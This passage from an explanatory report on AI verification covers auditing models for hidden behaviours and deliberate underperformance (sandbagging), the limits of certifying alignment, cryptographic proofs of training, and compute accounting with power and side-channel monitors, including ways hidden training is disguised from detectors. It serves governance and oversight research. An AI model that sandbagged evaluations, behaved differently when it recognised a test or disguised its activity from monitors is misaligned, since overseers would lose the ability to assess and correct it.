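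These success rates may be too optimistic for a real audit, where the auditor doesn't get ten guesses and doesn't know whether there is anything to find. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. Researchers may also be testing on models that are unusually easy to catch. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted medical biases. Auditors who could see only a model's output did much better when the model tended to state its bias openly (a correlation of 0.79), but models that don't state their bias are more worrying.

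*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on certain tests and three honest ones with odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart and could examine the models' activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three honest models. Detectors based on the activations correctly flagged one underperformer but also raised false alarms.

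The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It also improved some of the honest ones, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. As with backdoors, removing the problem was easier than detecting it. An auditor who wants to know what a model can do may therefore learn more from training it briefly than from trying to decide whether it is holding back. With so few models and one team of auditors, the experiment can't give reliable error rates.

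A newer method trains one model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this training doesn't require the description to be true. A description could contain the information the second model needs and still mislead a human reader.

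Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on tasks such as detecting when a model has made something up without saying so. They improved its results and reduced the number of false claims in its descriptions. Training improved performance on all the auditing tasks at first, but they found that longer training could make it worse on some. An auditor can use these descriptions to decide what to investigate, but would need other evidence before accusing a company or clearing it.

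### Can anyone certify that a model is aligned?

No current method supports the claim that a model is aligned, in the sense that it will reliably act as its developers and users intend in every situation. Behavioural tests cover only some situations, and the model may recognise them as tests. Tools for inspecting internals miss many planted behaviours, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours. A cryptographic proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has defined "aligned" as a condition a computer can check.

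In a September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The estimate is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, and outsiders can't recompute it as they can an accuracy score.

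Even graded judgements can be too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, praises the card's openness about its limits but argues that some of its conclusions go further than the methods allow. Reading a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down. The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests. Many of the AI systems that graded the model's behaviour came from the same family, so they may have agreed because they shared blind spots. The critic adds that none of this shows the model is unsafe.

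*The Evaluation Differential* proposes that auditors claim only what their evidence supports. Its audit procedure looks for signs that the model recognised the test, starting with differences in behaviour that outsiders can measure, and produces a limited claim instead of a score. For the hospital, the auditor might report that the model with a certain hash, running with certain instructions and filters, gave no help with cyberattacks in 3,000 fresh requests of a specified kind. The report could also put the failure rate for such requests below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and state how often the model showed signs of recognising the test. The hospital could then compare those requests with the ones its staff and patients make.

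## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

A developer that kept the right records during training can give good evidence that the run it describes produced a particular model. Proving that it left certain data out is much harder. Nobody has yet published a cryptographic proof that covers the whole training of a large language model.

Training records can reveal what tests of the finished model miss. An auditor who learns that a model trained on texts about breaking into computers knows what to examine more closely. Developers make claims about which data they included or excluded, how much computation they used, which procedure they followed, and whether they built the model from an existing one. The amount of computation matters legally in the European Union, where the AI Act sets a threshold of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk. Regulators currently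 rely on developers to report how much they used.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes how a developer can sign a list of dataset versions, training code, settings, chips, and start and end times, and tie the list to a hash of the finished model. The signature prevents anyone from attaching the list to a different model, but a developer can sign a false list.

### The training transcript

Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the software takes a batch of data, measures the model's error on it (the loss), and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error:

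W<sub>t</sub> = W<sub>t−1</sub> − η g<sub>t</sub>

Here W<sub>t</sub> stands for the weights after step t, g<sub>t</sub> for how the loss changes with each weight, and η for the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change. Anyone with the same weights, batch and settings can repeat the step and get almost the same result.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, used this to let developers prove that they had trained a model, for example after a theft. Their method works as follows:

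1. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved copies are called checkpoints. It also records the settings, which data went into each batch, and hashes of that data.
2. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it.
3. The verifier tests whether the first weights look random. If the developer started from an existing model, it must supply a record for that model too.
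4. The verifier reruns some of the segments between checkpoints and compares the results with the saved weights.

This record is called the training transcript. Later designs have the developer publish commitments as training proceeds, so it can't rewrite the early part of the transcript once it knows how the run ended.

The verifier has to allow for rounding differences, and can judge a mismatch by comparing it with how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved a distance of 10 and the rerun ends 0.2 from the saved checkpoint, the error is 2%. To save money, Jia and colleagues rerun only the segments with the largest weight changes, where they expect forgeries to be easiest to detect.

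Researchers first argued that forging a training transcript would take at least as much computation as training the model. Others then showed that false transcripts could pass the original checks. The expense of forgery is also not enough protection for some verifiers. It might deter a thief, but a company hiding its real training data from a regulator might be willing to pay for a second run.

### Tying the run to its data

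Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to catch a developer with that kind of budget. They removed its freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both now come from a random seed that depends on the whole dataset:

s = H(H(d<sub>1</sub>), H(d<sub>2</sub>), …, H(d<sub>n</sub>), r)

H is a hash function, d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>n</sub> are the items in the dataset, and r is a short random number that the developer picks so that it can try several seeds. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different seed. If the developer later declares a different dataset, it will require a different data order, which the checkpoints won't fit.

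To check the fit, the verifier uses the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as

M = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on the declared text)

Suppose a checkpoint has a loss of 3.0 on held-out text and 2.9 on text the developer says was just used for training. The difference, M, is 0.1. If M was about zero at the previous checkpoint, the model probably trained on that text between the two checkpoints.

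In a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, memorisation was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model had seen the data, then gradually faded. The same pattern appeared in other models with up to a billion parameters, though it was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. Testing for this pattern requires no retraining, so the verifier can check every segment. With a 1% sample of the data, the new checks added about 1.3% to the computation needed for training.

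The test can also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier measures memorisation changes for held-out text and finds the cut-off that 10% of them fall below. If the developer skipped all the declared data, about 10% of the changes for that data should fall below the cut-off too. If only 4% do, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the data. In the GPT-2 experiments, this estimate separated honestly reported segments from those with even small omissions.

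Undeclared data is a harder problem, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. Rerunning a segment can reveal it. When the researchers added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment of the GPT-2 run, the rerun no longer matched the checkpoint. But the verifier has to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which could be enough to plant a backdoor or train on copyrighted text.

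The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either. The model produces much of its own data during this kind of training, so the developer has no complete dataset to hash beforehand. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning has become an important part of training the strongest models.

### What rerunning 1% would catch

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100 chips, using about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Published estimates of the cost of such a run range from $60 million to $120 million. At $100 million, rerunning 1% of the training would cost about $1 million.

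How much this would catch depends on how finely the developer divides the run. The table uses the sampling formula from the discussion of recomputation and assumes the verifier picks segments at random. Each saved copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes.

| Segments in the run | Storage for the weights | Segments rerun | Altered share needed for a 95% chance of detection | Chance of detection if 1% are altered |
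|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81 terabytes | 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 810 terabytes | 10 | 26% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 8.1 petabytes | 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 81 petabytes | 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

The rerun costs about $1 million in every row. Shorter segments give the verifier more independent checks for the same money, but the developer has to store more data. The developer would need more storage than the table lists, because resuming training also requires the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight.

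If the developer altered only one segment, the chance of catching it would be 1% in every row. The verifier can raise that chance by running the memorisation test, which needs little compute, on every segment and then rerunning the suspicious segments.

Access may be a bigger obstacle. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce part of the run, and must see the weights, code and data. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. They also suggest that the developer rerun a chosen segment with more frequent checkpoints, until the remaining piece is small enough for the verifier to check.

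### Proofs of training that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the weights or data. But training is harder to prove than inference, because each training step also works backwards through the network to calculate how to change the weights.

Early proofs covered only simple models such as logistic regression. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkDL, which proves full training steps for networks with about 10 million parameters in tens of seconds. Kaizen, a 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network.

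The largest models with published proofs of training steps have 13 billion parameters, and those proofs cover only LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. For example, instead of changing the 25 million numbers in a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, LoRA might train two thin matrices with 80,000 numbers in total.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) presents a system that proves each fine-tuning step. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, each proof took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps would keep one chip busy for about 29 days, while the fine-tuning would take roughly 40 minutes. Proving one step for a 7-billion-parameter model also used 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fit on an 80-gigabyte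 chip only because the system handled one layer at a time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for a system that also ties the proof to a policy governing what data the developer may use. A laptop can check the final proof for the whole run in about 0.2 seconds. The size of the model is unclear, so these times don't show whether the method is faster than VeriLoRA's.

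In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model does on it, without proving any of the training steps. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. The system proves a test result, although the paper calls it a proof of training, so two developers with completely different training data could both pass.

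Proving every step of a large training run is not yet feasible. One published estimate puts the extra computation at about 500,000 times the original training, which would raise the cost of a $100 million run to $50 trillion. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only random samples of the calculation. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model design before training, and then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. The auditor would install a device to record the traffic between machines, which would make it harder to invent hashes for a run that never took place.

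They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the calculations exactly repeatable. This excludes the cost of producing the proofs. They list 13 open problems and expect a working prototype to take about 36 months. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or models that send each token to only a few specialised parts, as many leading models do.

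Hardware attestation is much closer to practical use. Chantasantitam and colleagues report less than 11% overhead for common operations, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current protected hardware is generally unsuitable for large-scale training.

### Counting the computation

A verified transcript also gives an estimate of the computation. Training a model like Llama takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens come to

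6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

A developer near a legal threshold has a reason to underreport the computation used in training. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer uses 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> on one run and the same number on a second run that continues from the first. Each run is below the threshold, but the finished model took 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The verifier therefore has to trace the weights back to their random initialization to count every run.

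*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each AI chip to count the operations that go into a model. Whenever one chip passed a result to another, it would attach a signed receipt for the operations that had gone into that result. The processors would have to avoid counting the same work twice when several later results depended on it. The receipts could also carry hashes of the training data.

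In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious, finding a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation companies now sell and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips. The Peigné-Lefebvre design would count computation without new AI chips, but it hasn't been built either.

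### Was the model derived from another?

Most developers who publish models start from someone else's model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no parent model listed. If a company passes off a modified public model as its own, any training record it supplies will leave out most of the model's history.

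Statistical tests on the weights can often reveal that two models were not trained independently. A neural network's internal units have no natural order, since shuffling them along with their connections leaves the model's outputs unchanged. If two models are trained from separate random starts, similar units will therefore land in the same positions only by chance. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check whether their positions agree. With four units, all four would line up by chance once in 24 tries. Real models have thousands of units per layer, so even partial agreement can be overwhelming evidence of a connection.

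Their tests identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs of models, including some in which one model had trained on another 750 billion tokens after its developers copied it. Someone could defeat the basic test by shuffling a model's units, so the researchers built a second test that realigns them first. The second test also works on models with different designs, but it doesn't give exact false-alarm rates.

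Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares small samples of models' weights, and needs about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes of data for a 7-billion-parameter model. In their test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 3%, which matters when the accusation is public. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's. That figure means little without the comparison to unrelated models, which typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model.

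Heavy fine-tuning can weaken some of these signals, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found for two older methods. Its own method still gave similarities close to 1 for every fine-tuned model it tested.

When a suspected copy's weights are secret, the original developer can use its own training transcript, which records the order of the training data, to test whether the model derives from its own. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) that models remember late training examples slightly better than early ones, and that this trace survives fine-tuning. If the developer shuffled its data, an unrelated model should not favour the later examples. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the probability of so strong a pattern arising by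 chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. The test works best if the service running the suspected copy reports the probability of each token. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs no transcript and instead checks whether a model's answers agree with those of its suspected parent more often than with those of unrelated models.

A company can also train a new model on another model's answers, which is known as distillation. The new model has its own weights, so weight tests treat the two models as unrelated. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) count this result as a success because their score separates copied weights from merely similar behaviour.

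In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) detect distillation by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. If the model's loss on teacher A's answers fell from 1.6 to 1.2 between versions, while its loss on teacher B's answers fell from 1.1 to 1.0, then A is the likelier teacher, even though the model still predicts B's answers better. This comparison identified the right teacher for all 19 models the researchers had distilled themselves. It assumes at most one teacher and needs an earlier version that hadn't already learned from that teacher.

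In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) instead trained sets of distilled and independent models for comparison. Their test caught every distilled model at a 2% false-alarm rate, but they tried it with only one teacher model.

None of these tests can establish that a company trained its model from scratch. A negative result might only mean that the verifier never compared the model with the right parent, or that the test was too weak.

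### Why exclusion is the hardest claim

A developer can show that it used a document by pointing to one segment of the transcript for the verifier to check, but to show that it didn't use the document, it has to account for every segment. Suppose the developer says it never trained on the auditor's 500 questions. At 100 tokens each, the questions would make up about three billionths of a dataset of 15.6 trillion tokens. They could all fit in one segment, and a verifier who reran 1% of the segments would probably miss it.

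The auditor could run the memorisation test on her own questions at each checkpoint, and a sudden jump would be suspicious. Finding no jump would be weaker evidence, because the effect may be too small to see or may fade before the next checkpoint.

"Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models" describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its dataset and weights, then proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then request a calculation on the committed data, such as a search of the complete dataset for the auditor's test questions, without seeing the data.

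A search for exact copies would miss a translation or the same question with different numbers. The auditor therefore has to define what counts as a copy of her question before the company can prove that the training data contains none. The questions could also have arrived indirectly, in text written by another model that had trained on them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests proving that all the data came from known, audited datasets, but calls this a naive solution. The company would then prove where its data came from instead of proving that the questions are absent, but somebody would have to audit every source, including any models that wrote some of the text.

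Even a perfect transcript covers only one run. The scheme by Choi and colleagues is designed to let a developer repeat a run with different seeds, and the transcript of one run doesn't show how many others there were. The company could give the auditor an accurate record of the hospital's model while training a more dangerous one elsewhere. To rule that out, the verifier would have to account for the company's chips as well as its models.

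## Can anyone verify that undeclared work did not happen?

A verifier can sometimes show that a company lacked the capacity for undeclared work above a certain size. This works only for chips the verifier knows about, and most of the methods have been tried on single chips or in simulations.

Suppose the company in the earlier example gives a regulator records of ten training runs to show that it isn't training a stronger model. Rerunning samples can show that the records are correct, but the records must also be complete to support the company's claim.

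*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies the same distinction to chips. Completeness means inspectors know about every chip that could train a model, and correctness means the known chips are doing what their owner declared.

The verifier can still check a negative claim by accounting for all the company's chips, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The company keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks it. The company then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

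Suppose the company has 100,000 H100 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The regulator confirms that declared work took 66 million of these and that the chips were idle for another 4 million, which leaves 2 million unexplained. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 7 million chip-hours if each chip runs at 40% of its rated speed, so the company can't have completed an undeclared run of that size in that month. But if 2 million hours go unexplained every month, it could finish one within four months. Better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models with less computation, so a number of unexplained hours that is harmless today may become harmful later.

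### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors can count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but inspectors need access to the buildings.

A chip could also prove its location remotely by signing replies to servers around the world. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server receives a reply within 4 milliseconds of its request, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. The weak point is the private key that signs the replies, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer from the declared location.

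Electricity use may reveal chips that are missing from the count. Parshall considers a draft treaty under which anyone could own a cluster of just under 16 H100s without registering it. Sixteen of these chips draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households use, and they run day and night. Most businesses use much less power when they are closed. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six typically had a load as steady as a group of AI chips would produce.

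Electricity companies already do similar checks to find stolen power. BC Hydro, which supplies British Columbia, compared the power it sent into parts of its network with the power its meters recorded there. This helped it cut theft by over 80%. Cannabis growers did much of the stealing, and Parshall estimates that each illegal site used about as much power as 16 chips.

Chips that share a meter with a large business are harder to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites use enough power to mask a 16-chip group, and that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations within two years would need about 131 such groups. If inspectors visited a random 2.3% of the sites over the two years, or roughly 2,700 a year, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group, by the same sampling formula as for false log entries. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000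 inspections a year.

Smaller runs are harder to catch. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would need only 13 groups, and finding one of them with the same confidence would take about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right site and that the chips use power from the grid.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more sceptical about power monitoring because it requires the electricity company's cooperation and someone hiding a data centre could generate power privately. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, but other large facilities draw as much, so the size of the load doesn't identify a site as AI. Parshall's approach is therefore most useful for telling inspectors where to look in a country whose government wants to find hidden data centres, since a rival state could supply false grid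 data.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

The verifier must also account for how the chips it has counted were used over time. Chips report their own activity, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, taken once a second, to detect training without slowing the chip down. But the readings pass through the company's software, which could send old readings in place of current ones. A meter on the power cable avoids this problem if the verifier owns it and the company can't tamper with it.

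Every operation takes energy, so the total energy a chip uses limits how much work it can have done. The limit is loose because the energy per operation varies a lot. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* Energy per operation differed by a factor of 13.5 between number formats, and by a factor of almost 2 depending on which numbers the chip multiplied. A verifier who sees a high energy reading therefore can't tell whether the declared work used more energy per operation than usual or the chip also did undeclared work.

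They calculate β, an upper limit on the hidden work that the meter can't exclude. It is a fraction of what the chip could do if it spent the whole period on work in the declared number format:

β = the smaller of h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) / r<sub>hidden</sub> + b and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r<sub>high</sub> and r<sub>low</sub> are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the lowest energy per hidden operation. b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and γ is how many times faster hidden operations could run than declared ones. The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the second is the one set by the time left over.

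On the A100, the three energies were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 trillionths of a joule, b was 0.26 and γ was 2. The worst case is h = 0.42, where both expressions equal about 1.16, so the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to about 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a faster format.

The real limit may be lower, since the formula assumes that everything favours the cheater at once. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues ran hidden work equal to 41% of capacity without using more energy than an honest run. The limit for a verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format is therefore between 41% and 116% of capacity. More information lowers the upper figure.

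| What the verifier knows or assumes, cumulatively | Hidden work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| The energy used and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs as much energy as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was active throughout, so its idle power was not at its lowest | 0.059 |

The drop to 0.34 depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet measure independently. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. The 0.071 figure depends on an assumption about hidden work that the verifier can't check. All the measurements come from one type of chip and its internal energy counter, and nobody has extended the formula to a whole data centre.

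A meter is more useful for checking a claim that a chip was idle. In that case h is zero, so the limit is b, or 0.26, even before the verifier learns anything else.

### Recognising training by its rhythm

The pattern of power use over time can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. In each training step, the chips calculate intensively, then use less power while they exchange results. Power use across the whole data centre therefore rises and falls about once per second, a regular rhythm that inference does not have.

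*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector needs only two meter readings a second. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small experiments, that disguise increased the computation needed for training by 93% to 267%.

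These results still need testing in a real data centre. Other equipment with a regular cycle can set off the detector, and devices that smooth a data centre's power use could weaken the signal.

A sensor next to the chip picks up much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe on the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't been trained on.

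They also tested four ways of disguising training, each time leaving that disguise out of the examples used to build the detector. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three disguises and 48% to 88% under the fourth. A rule based on the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised detection under the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

### Learning only what is allowed

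A detector trained on examples of cheating may miss a kind nobody thought of. If the company has to declare everything a chip will do, the verifier can instead record the declared work and treat anything else as suspicious.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach on one H200 with a small language model of 168 million parameters, recording 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and standing idle. The detector scores each five-second window by how much its pattern differs from recordings of that work, and it had no examples of training. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of answer-writing and idle time scored above it.

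It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor, which raises an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows. The test recordings included 188 complete episodes, lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in which the chip switched between declared inference and hidden training. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

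That false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the alarm came while it was idle. There were no alarms in the 29 minutes of declared inference, but a test that short is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour. The disguises also weren't designed to defeat this detector.

An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

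The method depends heavily on the recordings of declared work. The table compares the complete set with two incomplete ones.

| What the detector learned from | What set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and idle time | Answers and idle time | Detected all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Answers only | Answers only | An alarm was already on when 164 of the 188 episodes began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
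| Answers only | Answers and idle time | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |

The verifier would quickly notice the failure in the second row, because the monitor is nearly always in alarm. In the third row, no alarm goes off to reveal the failure. Idle time looks unusual to a detector that has learned only from answers, so including idle time when setting the threshold raises it so far that training passes too.

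A company could deliberately cause a silent failure by training during the recordings. When training made up about 5% of the windows used to set the threshold, the monitor missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work, and it still raised no alarms on declared work.

The verifier can fix this by controlling how the recordings are made. Inspectors need to make sure the company can't train during the recordings, and to spread the recordings over several days, because a detector that relied on a short recording from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The verifier can also test the monitor with known training. This would expose the failure in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of such training. It would not expose the deliberate corruption, because the corrupted monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training. The test therefore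 has to include training that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

### From one chip to a hundred thousand

One alarm every 8.8 hours is manageable for a single chip. Across 100,000 chips, the same rate would produce about 11,000 alarms an hour, spread fairly evenly if the alarms were independent. To get only one false alarm a day from the whole data centre, each chip would have to average 274 years between false alarms.

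The verifier could instead look for many alarms at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together. If each false alarm lasts one minute, about 190 of the 100,000 chips would show one at any moment. That number would usually stay between 160 and 220 if the alarms are independent, so a hidden run on 1,000 chips would stand out.

But alarms from different chips may not be independent. A software update or a hot afternoon could change the current in thousands of chips at once and look like a hidden run. Kimpson's experiment can't show how often this would happen because it used only one chip. A real service would also run many models under changing demand, and the verifier would need recordings of all of them.

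### Leaving no room for other work

Another approach is to restrict the chips so that they can do the declared work and little else. One way is to limit network traffic, since chips training a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a model to answer questions mostly send text.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. If each chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, the group sends out about half a megabyte of text per second. If the verifier allows twice that rate, sending one full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, about 200 gigabytes, would take more than two days. The group could still train a model on its own, but 128 H100s would take over six years to complete a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

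Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a similar design that also sends each request to a randomly chosen group of chips, which makes it harder for several groups to coordinate training. Neither design requires the verifier to read the traffic, but the equipment has to be inside the data centre because training traffic stays on its internal network. The limit doesn't stop the company from training smaller models, or show whether the text the chips produce is for customers or for the company's own research.

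The verifier can also fill up the chips' memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that at the May 2026 verification workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND proposed memory challenges or proofs of erasure as a foundation for showing what a data centre is doing.

Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the declared model needs 60. The verifier sends 19 gigabytes of random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. Random data can't be compressed, so the chip can return the pieces reliably only if it still holds nearly all the data. That leaves about 1 gigabyte for anything else, while even a model with 8 billion parameters usually needs about 16. The verifier also has to challenge the memory that holds the declared model, or the company could delete the model to make room.

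In a proof of erasure, the device overwrites its memory, which removes any hidden program, and proves that it has done so. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several software methods. One erases all the memory and has a mathematical security proof. Another needs less computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory. Two others are even faster but have no security proof.

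In both approaches, the chip has to respond faster than it could fetch the data from another machine. Even then, the company could load hidden work as soon as the check ended. Repeating the checks often would prevent this but would take time away from the declared work.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Physical measurements can't show what a company's work is for. The same model on the same chips could be helping a customer with a spreadsheet or designing the company's next model. In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, who want AI companies to slow down, proposed regular reports on what companies use their AI systems for.

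Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any limit on AI development short of switching off the chips needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the limit on chips nobody was monitoring. An auditor would have to verify that the disclosure is correct, meaning it matches the computing the auditor can see, and that it is complete, meaning there is no hidden computing.

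Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how the reports would work:

1. The company logs every job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
2. It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit.
3. AI systems and staff sort the jobs by purpose, and the company estimates how much of its computing was idle.
4. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
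5. An outside auditor verifies them.

In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing for research to make AI more capable. It uses 19% to serve customers, plus another 2% for customer use that it also feeds back into training. Safety filters and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. A company that agreed to slow down might cut capability work, including that 2%, from 66% of its computing to 20%.

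Deciding which projects count as capability research is partly a matter of judgement. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they acknowledge many edge cases. They suggest that each report describe perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as something else, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing each project used. If 10% of that computing went to misclassified projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would be 26%. The reader would also have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

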